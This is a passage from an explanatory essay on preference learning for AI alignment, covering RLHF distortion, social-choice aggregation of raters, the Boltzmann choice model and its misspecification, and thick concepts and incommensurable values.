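| β | Chance of choosing the better answer at the largest possible gap | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Highest distortion possible with RLHF |
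|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 4 | 98% | 2.07 | 4.30 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The third column applies when there are many possible answers and each person makes one comparison. Some loss is unavoidable, because a small group may value one answer very highly while everyone else slightly prefers any other answer to it. If the group sizes make every comparison split evenly, no one can identify the valuable answer from the data.

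Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) has the lowest distortion in the table. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in more than half of comparisons, without fitting a reward function. However, its low distortion is a worst-case guarantee. With only A and B to choose from, NLHF would also pick A, because A wins 52% of the time.

RLHF does worse when engineers limit how far the trained model can drift from the starting model, as they normally do. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with β, while NLHF's guarantee stays the same. DPO has the same weakness as RLHF. In their proof, most comparisons involve a popular answer that the starting model almost never gives. The fitted rewards are accurate for that answer at the expense of two others, and the limit on drift forces the system to choose between those two.

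That proof requires the compared answers to differ greatly from what the starting model would produce. Usually the model produces the answers itself, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be in that case. Halpern and colleagues list a 2026 follow-up that Haghtalab co-wrote, and its title describes RLHF as "a decent utilitarian aligner".

Typical losses may be much smaller than these limits. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) tested standard reward learning on simulated users modelled on real people, and found that the results differed from the population's average preferences in 12% of cases. A different formula for fitting the reward reduced this to 8% without extra data. The formula's guarantee requires people's differences to be symmetric around the average, which they are not in the example with A and B.

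### The defence that pooling is a social choice

An engineer might reply that a pooled reward function records a collective decision and isn't supposed to describe any individual. An election result doesn't describe any single voter either, and that doesn't make it inaccurate. On this view, engineers can drop the claim that the reward function represents each rater's values.

This is a reasonable reading of the method, but its designers justified it differently. Micha (2025), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, points out that fitting a Bradley–Terry model assumes that raters are making noisy estimates of a shared truth. She argues that when raters legitimately disagree, we should judge the method as we judge voting rules, by whether it meets conditions such as respecting unanimous preferences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) observes that DPO has no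 theory of whose preferences count, so switching to DPO doesn't avoid the problem.

The engineer would then have to show that Borda is a good rule for the decisions the system makes. It may well be a good rule for setting a public chatbot's default tone, where an answer that few people dislike is a good outcome. It is much harder to defend for the Pell Grants, where it lets many people's mild preferences outweigh a few people's serious needs. Still, giving extreme preferences less weight has some advantages. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

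Training would also have to implement the rule. The Borda result gives every answer its own score, but a real reward function has to score answers nobody has rated, so its scores depend on shared parameters. Micha reports that when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, the fitted function can rank one answer above another even though every rater prefers the second. It can also contradict a consistent majority ranking that other weights would have reproduced. She describes an alternative rule that avoids both failures. The proofs show that these failures can happen, but not how often they occur in large reward models.

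Small choices in preparing the data can also change the rule. Some engineers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's verdict before fitting. Halpern and colleagues explain that this produces the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. A's 52% of the vote against B then counts as much as 100% would. Near-copies of an answer can also change a Borda ranking. A proposed correction gives less weight to answers in crowded regions, but someone still has to decide which answers count as similar.

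Finally, the engineer would have to defend how the raters were hired and how the answers were sampled, since these choices determine who votes and what they vote on. Whether raters have any authority to decide for other people is a separate question. Raters may also vote strategically. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that a rater can steer the trained model by misstating how often she prefers each answer. Its own analysis suggests that this opportunity disappears in the limiting case where raters always choose the answer they prefer.

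### Recording who rated what

Average utility cannot in general be inferred from anonymous comparisons, but even a little information about who made them helps. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of comparisons by the same person to correct DPO approximately. These pairs show how much people differ over two answers, just as asking everyone twice would reveal the two groups behind A's 52%.

They also show how to find the best policy exactly, but this requires far more ratings. Someone of every type has to rate every pair, and the method then uses only the pairs on which all of them agree. If there were ten types and each was equally likely to choose either answer, they would all agree on about one pair in 500. With more than three types, no method that, like this one, trains the model directly without a reward function can use the other pairs and still guarantee finding the best policy. Fitting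 a separate reward function for each type would avoid discarding those pairs, but it requires more training and storage.

Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, calculated how many times each person would have to repeat a comparison for engineers to rank chatbots by average utility across people and tasks. If engineers estimate each person's utility gap between two chatbots in the obvious way and average the results, the number of repetitions needed quadruples each time the smallest gap in average utility between two chatbots halves. Better estimators need only a fixed number of extra repetitions per halving, and no method can improve on that in the worst case. One estimator, which randomises the number of repetitions, needed between 1 and 2.24 on average in simulations. The number of separate people and tasks needed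 still quadruples with each halving.

Existing data fall short of this. Aiyer and Shao note that a Chatbot Arena dataset from January 2024 had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. Their method also requires each repetition to be independent of the last. Someone who remembers her first answer will probably give it again, which would look like a strong preference even if hers is weak.

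Response times may be an easier source of information to collect. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses a psychological model in which people decide faster when the gap in value between two options is larger, so a quick choice indicates a strong preference. It aims to recover the average gap across raters, but it assumes that all raters need the same amount of evidence before they answer, so a naturally cautious rater would appear to have weak preferences.

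None of these records solves the problem of comparing people. The methods of Aiyer and Shao and of the response-time paper assume a common scale, so they would still treat the smaller group's reliable choices as strong preferences. Egalitarian alternatives to the average, such as maximising the product of people's utilities, need even more information. Shirali and colleagues prove that only weighted sums of people's rewards give a ranking that doesn't depend on where each person's zero lies, and comparisons never reveal a person's zero. Halpern and colleagues nevertheless report that two comparisons per rater can be enough to pursue these egalitarian goals under certain conditions.

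Personalisation avoids much of this by giving A to people who prefer A and B to the rest. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies whether a system can infer a new person's reward function from a few of her comparisons. *PEBS* (2026) uses partial pooling, which adjusts for each rater's use of the scoring scale while borrowing information from other raters. A personalised system doesn't have to weigh one person's gap against another's, as long as each answer affects only the person who receives it. But some decisions need a single policy for everyone, and Shirali and colleagues give shared standards of truth and safety as examples.

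## When an inaccurate model still finds the right reward

An engineer can admit that people don't choose by the Boltzmann rule and still hold that the rule leads to the right reward, or to one close enough to act on. She would then reject the dilemma's third premise, that the learned reward is only as good as the model behind it. Some errors are harmless. Knox and colleagues showed, for example, that a system can behave correctly even if engineers mistake scores based on regret for rewards. Whether other errors are harmless depends on what the model gets wrong and how the system uses the reward.

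### The rule that assumes least

One argument for the Boltzmann rule is that it follows from very little. Jeon and colleagues derive it for a person who satisfices, which means that she does well enough on average without always choosing the best option. Suppose that three answers have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and that an engineer knows only that the answers a rater picks have an average reward of 1.575. Many habits fit:

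| Habit | A (reward 2) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 0) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never picks B | 0.79 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Never picks C | 0.575 | 0.425 | 0 | 0.68 |
| Boltzmann rule, β = 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.83 |

Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. The first two habits each rule out an answer, and the engineer has no evidence for doing so. The principle of maximum entropy recommends the most spread-out probabilities that fit what she knows. She therefore maximises

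−(the sum of P(c) · ln P(c) over every option c)

while keeping the total probability at 1 and the average reward at 1.575. Giving these two conditions the multipliers λ and β, and setting the derivative for each P(c) to zero, yields

−ln P(c) − 1 + λ + β · r(c) = 0

So P(c) is proportional to exp(β · r(c)), which is the Boltzmann rule. The multiplier β is whatever value gives the right average reward, and here β is 1. A rater whose picks have a lower average reward has a lower β, and a rater whose picks average 1, no better than chance, has a β of zero.

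The argument starts from the small assumption that the rater does better than chance by her own reward function. Mindermann and Armstrong showed that choices alone can't establish this. The larger problem is that if the engineer maximises entropy over ten evenings at once, knowing only the average reward, the ten choices come out independent of one another.

Suppose that fruit is better than crisps for the woman in the kitchen by a gap of 1, so that with β = 1 the rule predicts she will pick fruit on 73% of evenings. She then has ten exhausting days and eats crisps every evening. Under the rule, the chance of this is about one in 500,000, compared with one in 23 if crisps were better by the same gap. A learner that started with even odds would now put the odds at 22,000 to 1 that crisps are better for her. But if tiredness explains all ten choices, they are closer to one piece of evidence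 than to ten. The engineer didn't know how the woman's errors were connected, but using the rule meant assuming that they weren't. That assumption is a reasonable default when errors are scattered slips, but it is dangerous when they are systematic.

### Which wrong models are good enough

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which errors various models can tolerate. They consider two choice rules: f, which the learner assumes, and g, which the person really follows. If her true reward function is R, her behaviour is g(R). Given unlimited data, the learner finds a reward function R′ that explains this behaviour under its own assumption:

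f(R′) = g(R)

The assumed rule f is robust to misspecification with g if R′ is equivalent to R, whatever R is. Skalse and Abate use a weaker standard of equivalence, which requires the same courses of action to be best under R′ and R, and a stronger one, which requires all courses of action to be ranked in the same order under both. The definition also requires that f be able to produce any behaviour that g produces, since otherwise the learner could observe behaviour that is impossible under its model.

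By the weaker standard, the Boltzmann rule identifies the best actions as long as the person takes them more often than any others in every situation, and takes every action at least occasionally. The exact frequencies don't matter. Suppose that a person facing the answers worth 2, 1 and 0 picks A half the time, B 20% of the time and C 30% of the time. With β = 1 and B fixed at zero, the fitted rewards are 0.92 for A and 0.41 for C. Both gaps are wrong, and B and C are in the wrong order, but A is still on top. A system using these rewards will supply the best answer as long as A is available, but if A runs out, it will supply C, the worst answer, instead of B.

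Getting the whole ranking right is much harder. The Boltzmann rule meets this stronger standard only if nothing except its value of β is wrong.

The assumption that people choose perfectly is not robust to any error, by either standard. A learner that makes this assumption treats every action a person takes as among the best, so a single mistake makes it rate a bad action as highly as a good one. This fits the simulations by Shah and colleagues, in which a learner that assumed the Boltzmann rule did better than one that assumed perfect planning.

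With these results, the engineer only has to show that people choose the best option more often than any other, which is much easier to defend than the claim that choice probabilities rise exponentially with reward. But this is still a claim about how people behave, and it has to hold in every situation. It fails for a person who makes the same mistake on most evenings when they are tired, and more data from those evenings won't help.

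The result also doesn't carry over neatly to paired comparisons. Suppose A is the best of three answers and C the worst, and raters pick the better answer more often than not in every pair. They choose A over B and A over C 51% of the time each, but B over C 99% of the time, because B and C are so alike that the difference is obvious. If every pair is compared equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by their share of wins, which is 74% for B, 51% for A and 25% for C, so B comes first. No rewards could produce these three percentages under the model, so the example falls outside Skalse and Abate's definition, but real raters could behave this way.

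### A wrong discount factor

For decisions that play out over time, the model must also include how much the person cares about the future, usually as a discount factor that multiplies the value of a reward once for each step of delay. Suppose a person with a discount factor of 0.8 can choose between a prize worth 10 now and one worth 15 in three steps. The later prize is worth 15 × 0.8³, or 7.68, to her now, so she takes the 10.

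A learner is given the value of the first prize, 10, and assumes a discount factor of 0.95. If she chose perfectly with that factor, she would wait for any later prize worth more than 10 ÷ 0.95³, or about 11.7. Because she took the first prize, the learner infers that the later one is worth less than 11.7, when it is really worth 15.

Assuming the Boltzmann rule does not help. With β = 1, the person takes the first prize 91% of the time, from which the learner infers that the later prize has a present value of 7.68. Dividing by 0.95³ gives about 9, so the learner ranks the later prize below the first. A system that could hand over either prize immediately would therefore give her the first, although she values the later one more. If the delay fell to one step, she would want to wait, because 15 × 0.8 is 12, but a system using the learned reward and the assumed discount factor would take the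 10. She has made no systematic mistake by her own standards, and the whole error comes from the learner's assumption about how she treats delay.

Skalse and Abate proved that none of the three standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor. The three are perfect choice, the Boltzmann rule and maximal causal entropy, in which a person trades some reward for randomness over the whole course of action. They showed in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that even a minute difference between the assumed and true discount factors can cause a large error in the inferred reward.

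The reason is that a reward function can include rewards that cancel out at one discount factor but not at another. For example, it could add 950 at one step and subtract 1,000 at the next. At a discount factor of 0.95, these two rewards have a combined value of 950 − 0.95 × 1,000 = 0. A learner that assumes 0.95 therefore predicts the same behaviour with or without them, and can't tell from the data whether to include them in the reward function. For a person whose factor is 0.96, their combined value is −10. If both amounts were a thousand times larger, it would be −10,000, which could outweigh everything else she cares about.

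Skalse and Abate measure such errors on a scale where 0 means two reward functions rank all courses of action identically and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders. Any difference in discount factors, however small, can produce an error of about 0.5, the typical distance between two unrelated reward functions. An engineer can't easily avoid the problem by looking up the right factor, because published estimates of how people discount vary widely.

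False assumptions about how the world works cause the same trouble. Skalse and Abate describe a grid with slippery ground, where someone who tries to move right is equally likely to land directly to the right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. If one reward function gives 1 for each of these landings, and another gives −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for either diagonal, both average 1 and so lead to the same behaviour. But a learner that assumes moves are exact would treat the first as rewarding a move to the right and the second as punishing it. People can hold false beliefs too, and Hong and colleagues cite findings that they underestimate inertia and overestimate their control over chance events.

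These are worst-case theorems, and they allow some very strange reward functions. A learner that favours simple ones would be unlikely to infer a loan of 950,000. Skalse and Abate point out that restricting the possible rewards can remove the problem. If only one event carries any reward, for instance, the discount factor doesn't affect which course of action is best. In the first paper, they also expected nearly correct assumptions to lead to similar rankings. The later paper shows that this isn't guaranteed for unrestricted rewards, but it may still usually happen. The example with two prizes is more worrying in practice, because an ordinary error about someone's patience is enough to cause the problem, even without a strange reward function.

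They also prove that tiny changes in observed behaviour can produce large errors in the inferred reward, for any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with reward. This result sounds worse than it is. The simplest case is someone who is almost indifferent between two snacks. If she picks crisps 51% of the time, a shift of two percentage points reverses the inferred preference. The scale counts this as a complete failure because it doesn't measure how much the choice matters, but she would hardly notice which snack she got. The theorem also covers cases in which the rewards are large, and those are harder to dismiss.

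### When small errors stay small

Hong and colleagues asked the same question and reached a more hopeful answer, although one of their two main results is discouraging. They prove that in tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as turning a dial to any point between 0 and 1, there could be a person who differs from the assumed model as little as you like but whose reward the learner gets badly wrong. This is true for any set of observed actions.

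In their example, a single number θ describes what a person wants. When θ is near 0, she gets more reward from low settings of the dial, and when it is near 1, from high ones. Suppose θ is near 0, but she greatly overvalues a narrow range of settings around the top. If the learner sees only one action, at the very top of the dial, it wrongly infers that θ is near 1. This can happen even when the range is so narrow that her behaviour as a whole hardly departs from the model. For it to happen in practice, people's mistakes would have to fall on exactly the actions the learner happened to observe, and Hong and colleagues think this unlikely.

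Their encouraging result is a bound:

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2 ÷ c) × D

D measures how far the person's behaviour diverges from what the model predicts for someone with her true reward, averaged over the situations she gets into. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The constant c depends on the model and the person. The bound on the squared error is proportional to D, so reducing D to a quarter only halves the largest error it allows.

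The result requires that a single reward function fits the data best, and that both the person and the model satisfy a condition called strong log-concavity. This means that if you plot the log probability of any action against θ, the curve bends downwards everywhere at a rate of at least c. Roughly, once an action becomes less likely as θ rises, it can't become more likely again as θ rises further.

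Many everyday choices seem to meet this condition, but Hong and colleagues found a simple one that doesn't. On a small grid, the value of going up is the larger of θ and 10 − θ, so going up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6. Similarly, a man might take the bus into town if he badly wants to see a film or if he badly wants new shoes. Seeing him on the bus suggests that he has one of these desires, but doesn't show which one.

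Even when both conditions hold, the guarantee can be weak. For one Bradley–Terry comparison with β = 1, c is the smallest value of p × (1 − p) over the gaps the engineer considers possible, where p is the predicted probability of choosing the first option. If gaps can be as large as 5, c is about 0.0066, and the bound is about 300 times D. Suppose a person picks the better option 90% of the time when the model, given the true gap, predicts 95%. The inferred gap is then too small by 0.75, but the bound allows an error of 2.5.

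Hong and colleagues also bound the effect of a wrong discount factor. Their result doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate's, because they assume a unique best-fitting reward function, which excludes all the imaginary loans. But the bound is very loose. For two actions, rewards of up to 15, and discount factors of 0.8 and 0.95, the upper bound on D is 900.

Skalse and Abate object that this uniqueness fails in most real cases, and that Hong and colleagues leave open whether strong log-concavity typically holds. They also object to measuring error by the distance between reward functions. Two functions with tiny rewards can be very close and still rank everything in opposite orders. Doubling every reward can move a function far from the original without changing any ranking. Hong and colleagues acknowledge the first and last of these limits, and say that relying on their bound when its conditions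 fail could lead to catastrophically bad inferences without anyone knowing.

Their experiments offer some reassurance. They simulated people who crossed grids with lava while underestimating how often they would slip, or while caring too little about the future. In both cases, the error in the inferred reward grew gradually as the bias increased. They then asked ten people to land a simulated spacecraft. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players, and gave the learner a series of models ranging from nearly perfect piloting to this imitation. As the model became more like the players, the inferred reward became more accurate, with no sudden failures.

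This is good evidence that better models of people help in tasks like this one. But the learner only had to infer where the landing pad was between the left and right edges of the screen. This limited the possible rewards so much that few of the strange alternatives in the theorems could arise.

### Simulated people with known biases

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested a wider range of biases, again on simulated people. They explain that real volunteers would be of little use because checking an inferred reward requires knowing the true one. In their main experiment, each simulated person had one of 64 possible reward functions and moved around a small random world. Some were short-sighted or too optimistic. Others overestimated their control over chance, weighed losses too heavily, or cared only about the most intense moment of an experience.

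When the learner treated these people as Boltzmann choosers, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guesses. In one grid, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because she doesn't look far enough ahead to notice a larger one. A learner that assumes the Boltzmann rule concludes that the distant reward can't be much larger. She makes this mistake consistently, so the action she takes most often is not the best one, and the guarantee that Skalse and Abate proved for the Boltzmann rule doesn't apply.

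The results were very different when the learner knew the bias. For every type except the one based on how people perceive gains and losses, there was some level of bias at which the person's behaviour revealed more about her reward than perfectly rational behaviour would have. A driving simulation shows why. A car has to merge into a lane, and a driver who plans well ahead merges in much the same way whether she cares a lot about speed or only a little. A short-sighted driver who cares a lot about speed starts to overtake. The learner had four possible reward functions to choose from and knew how far ahead each driver planned:

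| Steps the driver planned ahead | Typical probability that the learner gave to the true reward |
|---|---|
| 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 44% |
| 7 | 25% |

The percentages convert the published scores into a geometric mean. A learner that was only guessing would score 25%.

Chan and colleagues proved that ordinary Boltzmann noise can be informative in the same way, since how often a person errs indicates how much two options differ in reward. The result shows an advantage of learning from people who choose by the Boltzmann rule, but it doesn't justify assuming the rule for people who don't.

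The learner's model of the bias didn't always need to be precise. In many cases, the learner did much better than with the Boltzmann rule when its model had the right type of bias but the wrong strength. It also did better when the model had the wrong kind of short-sightedness, for example when the person planned only a few steps ahead but the model assumed steep discounting of the future. So an inaccurate model can be good enough, but in these simulations it had to include the bias, even if it got the amount wrong. Such a model needs a fuller account of the person's psychology, although its structure can still be thin.

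### Fitting the rationality parameter

An engineer who has no model of a person's biases could still adjust β and treat the biases as random error. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) compared the common default of β = 1 with a value estimated from how often people fell short of a known goal. They then used that estimate to interpret the same people's behaviour when the learner didn't know the goal.

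When simulated people followed the Boltzmann rule, a fitted β worked almost as well as the true one. When people were short-sighted or focused on intense moments, fitting β made assuming the Boltzmann rule less harmful, but the results were often still much worse than when the bias was known. Fitting β made little difference when people were too optimistic or pessimistic. The best β for them changed from one goal to the next, so a value estimated on a known goal was a poor guide to the best value for an unknown one.

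The learner could also fail when the model fit well. The Boltzmann rule could closely reproduce the behaviour of extremely short-sighted people with nearly any of the candidate rewards, so the learner couldn't identify the true one.

Ghosal and colleagues also found that overestimating β is worse than underestimating it, so they recommend guessing low when in doubt. If a person makes a mistake that loses her 2 units of reward, a learner with β = 1 assigns her choice a probability of at most e⁻², or 14%, under her true reward. With β = 5 the limit is e⁻¹⁰, less than one in 20,000, so one such mistake can make the learner reject her true reward. A β that is too low slows learning, but if the person never errs, her true reward remains among those that fit best.

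These results are consistent with Skalse and Abate's proof that a wrong β does no harm, because the proof assumes unlimited data and lets the learner rescale the rewards to compensate. Ghosal and colleagues' learner saw five pieces of feedback at a time and chose from a fixed list of 1,000 reward functions. A wrong β also matters more when a system combines several kinds of evidence, because β then affects how much weight each kind gets. In a study with seven people, the controls were made to slip so that demonstrating a route was difficult, while comparing two routes was easy. Estimating β separately for each task helped with the demonstrations and did no harm with the comparisons. It helped most when the system could choose which kind of feedback to ask for. The sample was very small, though the result is what one would expect.

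The method depends on tasks for which engineers can give people a goal. They can tell someone to reach a coloured square, but they can't tell her what to value in a friendship and then measure how often she fails to pursue it. Ghosal and colleagues suggest that engineers could instead estimate β and the reward together from ordinary behaviour, but this would bring back the problem of separating what people want from how poorly they pursue it.

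### Trusting some answers less than others

A single β can only make a learner trust all of a person's choices more or less. In May 2026, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, proposed giving each comparison its own value. A language model reads the question, the two answers and the rater's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The method then sets

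β = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−k · (t − D)))

where t is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half and k controls how sharply it falls. With t = 0.5 and k = 10, an answer with a 10% probability of bias gets a β of 0.98, while one with a 90% probability gets 0.02.

One of their examples is a well-known puzzle about Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate. Most people say she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The method bases β on the rater's answer as well as the question, so a rater who avoids this mistake keeps a high β.

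Horter and colleagues tested the method on a set of about 29,000 questions designed to provoke cognitive biases. They simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four, fitted a reward function to these preferences and trained a language model on it. The trained model then answered new questions:

| Training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 42.4% |
| Biased preferences, β = 1 | 1.8% |
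| Biased preferences, β adjusted for each comparison | 67.6% |

Other fixed values of β did no better than β = 1, as Skalse and Abate's theorems would suggest. The simulated raters chose the wrong answer more often than the right one, so changing β for all of them would change the size of the inferred reward gap but not its direction. Letting β vary between raters can reverse the direction. With three biased votes for each unbiased one, the correct answer gets the higher reward if the unbiased vote has more than three times the β of the others.

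The improvement depended almost entirely on how well the judge recognised each type of bias. For the 21 types it recognised more than 85% of the time, the share of correct answers rose by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four types on which it was close to guessing, the gain was at most one point. The researchers also helped the judge by using 20 labelled examples of each type to correct it where it was systematically backwards, and by choosing t and k according to how well they separated right answers from biased ones.

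The experiment shows that varying β can work when questions have correct answers and a judge can recognise the errors. It doesn't show how often real raters make such errors, since the biased votes were simulated. Horter and colleagues also acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism. They reply that they do so only where long-running psychological research has found people to be less rational. That is a fair answer for the Linda puzzle, where most people would accept the correction once they saw the reason. It is much less convincing for the woman who eats crisps when tired, since her choice may not be a mistake. Either way, the method no longer relies on the error being harmless, because the judge has to identify the error and correct for it.

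### Where the defence succeeds

The claim that the model's error does no harm is strongest for single decisions with clear, immediate results. A rater comparing two short factual answers doesn't have to weigh rewards at different times or predict how a machine will move, so a wrong discount factor or a false belief about physics can do little to distort the inference. If she usually picks the better answer, and the comparisons are about equally hard, the better answers will tend to get higher rewards even if the model's probabilities for her choices are quite inaccurate.

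It also helps if the engineer already knows most of what the reward looks like. When the task is to find a landing pad, or to learn which colour of floor a robot should avoid, the engineer has only a few numbers to estimate and can rule out most of the strange alternative rewards. All of those alternatives would remain possible if the reward function had to cover everything a person cares about.

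The system should then use the reward in circumstances much like those where it learned it, and mostly to find the best option. Skalse and Abate point out that none of the standard models can guarantee that a reward will carry over to a world that works differently, even if the model describes the person perfectly. Two reward functions can lead to the same behaviour in the old world but different behaviour in the new one, and the data come only from the old one. This is a strong objection to using the defence for ambitious value learning.

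Finally, the best option has to be the most common choice in each situation, and the engineer needs some reason to believe this besides the choices themselves. In a game with known rewards, the engineer can check. In the kitchen, suppose fruit is better for the woman every evening. The Boltzmann rule will assign fruit the higher reward if she picks it on most tired evenings and most rested ones. If she picks crisps whenever she is tired, the rule will assign crisps the higher reward on those evenings, and a longer shopping record will only strengthen that mistaken inference.

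## What a ranking leaves out: reasons and values

Two women each choose fruit over crisps on 73% of evenings, so under a Boltzmann rule with β = 1, the reward for fruit is 1 higher than the reward for crisps for both women. Suppose the rule is right, so that fruit really is better for each woman by that amount and the evenings with crisps are mistakes. But one woman chooses fruit because she is cutting down on salt, and the other because she likes sweet things. When the shop starts selling unsalted crisps and chocolate, the first woman would welcome the unsalted crisps and the second the chocolate. Their records are identical, so a shopping system that learned only from them will buy the same things for both women.

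Describing the snacks in more detail doesn't help. An engineer could make the reward a weighted sum of saltiness and sweetness, but the crisps are salty and not sweet, while the fruit is sweet and not salty. The choices therefore fit a reward based only on avoiding salt as well as one based only on sweetness. A thin preference model can predict choices accurately, and even have the right reward for every option it has seen, but still fail on a new one because it leaves out why people preferred what they did.

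### Thick concepts

People often explain their preferences with words that are more specific than "better". In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams distinguished thin concepts, such as *good*, *right* and *ought*, from thick ones, such as *cruel*, *courageous* and *selfish*. Thin concepts evaluate something but describe little or nothing about it, while thick concepts both evaluate and describe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* gives the example of calling an act selfish, which condemns the act and also implies that the person put herself ahead of others. Williams called thick concepts "guided by the world", because whether one applies depends on the facts, and "action-guiding", because one that applies often gives someone a reason to act.

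A reward contains only the evaluation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* describes an argument by the philosopher John McDowell that bears on whether a system could still learn a thick concept from a list of approved and condemned cases. The argument concerns an outsider who doesn't share or understand the sexual morality behind the word "chaste". If the concept were a plain description with approval attached, the outsider could learn the description from examples and then predict what insiders would call chaste in new cases. McDowell thought the outsider would fail, because only someone who understands the point of the concept can see what its cases have in common. Williams agreed that an anthropologist would at least have to imagine sharing the insiders' point of view.

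The argument depends on a premise about what outsiders can learn, which philosophers have defended mostly by appealing to its plausibility. Language models offer a way to test it, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite evidence that the models can often use evaluative adjectives in appropriate contexts. The models may have picked up enough of the point of these words, or the outsider's task may be easier than McDowell thought. Either way, the models learned from human writing, which is full of reasons, and not from rankings alone.

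Writers also disagree about which concepts are thick. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat helpfulness and honesty as values with rich content, whereas the online essay *Thin Alignment Can't Solve Thick Problems* lists both as thin. Part of the disagreement is about tests. The essay's criticism is that benchmarks reduce honesty to avoiding factual falsehoods, but a thick concept can have a thin test. Smart and colleagues also had trouble with the label, agreeing with one another only about half the time when they sorted papers into thin and thick. It is clearer to ask whether a model represents the reasons for a preference than whether it is thin or thick.

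### Preferences built from reasons

If people construct their preferences with such concepts, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold, forming a preference can require reasoning. A reviewer judging whether a research paper is novel compares it with existing knowledge in the field. An observer judging whether an act helped someone works out what that person was trying to do and whether the act contributed to it. Novelty and helpfulness are not surface features like an answer's length, so adding a few more measurements to a reward function may not capture them.

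They conclude that a model without reasons is unlikely to extend someone's preferences to new options in ways she would endorse. Such a model can still predict some of her choices. A music service, for example, can predict which unfamiliar song she will play from what similar listeners play, without knowing her reasons. But it needs more than her play count to predict whether she will be glad she spent the evening listening.

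Edelman and colleagues point out that a preference ordering also can't represent the reasons behind people's values. Someone may value honesty because it makes trust possible, or value health in order to be there for their children. When two groups disagree about free speech, each can give reasons, and the other can answer them. A preference model records only that one group ranks free speech above moderating content and the other does the reverse, as if the disagreement were a matter of taste.

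### Values that share no scale

A person's reasons may also not be enough to rank her options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone who can stay in a democratic country, where she is at severe risk of poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may be unable to say that either choice is better, yet not think they are equally good. Philosophers call such options incommensurable.

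The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains the main argument that such cases exist, using Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a legal career with slightly higher pay would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be. So neither of the original careers is better than the other, and they aren't equally good.

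A single number can't represent this. If both careers have a reward of 5 and the raise adds 0.1 to the legal career, the legal career has the higher reward. The Boltzmann rule with β = 1 then predicts that people will pick it 52.5% of the time, which in most datasets looks the same as an even split. The prediction is therefore nearly correct, but a system that maximises the reward would make her a lawyer because of a trivial raise.

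Philosophers reply to the argument in several ways, with different consequences for preference models. If the chooser only lacks information, one career is better or the two are equal, and a single scale could still be right. If the word "better" is vague, there may be no fact about exactly where each career belongs on the scale, so a range of scores would be more accurate than a single number. Ruth Chang holds that the careers are "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal, which a single number cannot express. A learner trained only on choices can't determine which of these views is correct. It could still avoid the worst mistake by detecting a hard choice and leaving it to the person. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour richer representations partly because these make hard choices explicit.

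### Evaluate, commensurate, decide

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three stages. Suppose someone asks a friend what she thinks of his poem, and she could either praise it or point out its flaws. In the first stage, she evaluates each reply separately for kindness and for honesty. In the second, she commensurates the two values, weighing them against each other as far as she can. She may put kindness first for a child's first poem and honesty first for an application to a writing course. If the poet is about to quit his job to write, she may have no settled way to weigh them, so this stage leaves the replies unranked. In the third, she decides what to do, given whatever ranking she has.

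A thin model merges the first two stages into one number. If the friend starts to criticise poems more often, the model can record that the reward of criticism has gone up, but not whether she now cares more about honesty or has come to think criticism is kind. These changes would affect her other choices differently. If she cares more about honesty, she may also stop telling people she likes their haircuts when she doesn't.

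Multi-objective reinforcement learning already provides the tools for a simple version, because it gives each outcome a list of rewards instead of one. A rule for the second stage could give one value absolute priority, or require the kindest reply that contains nothing false.

Learning the stages from behaviour is harder. In principle, a system could work backwards from decisions, as inverse reinforcement learning does, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that decisions alone contain enough information about the concepts behind them. They suggest taking knowledge of these concepts from language models and placing it inside a more structured model of human thinking.

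### Thick models of value

In December 2025, Edelman and colleagues proposed a research programme on what they call thick models of value, structured representations that capture shared norms, carry over to new situations, and separate values from other influences on choice, such as fads and addictions. Edelman and colleagues compare such a model to a grammar, which limits the form of a sentence without dictating what anyone says. A model might accept only values that people hold for their own sake, for example, or only norms that a community actually practises. It might also require a new value to correct an error or omission in an old one.

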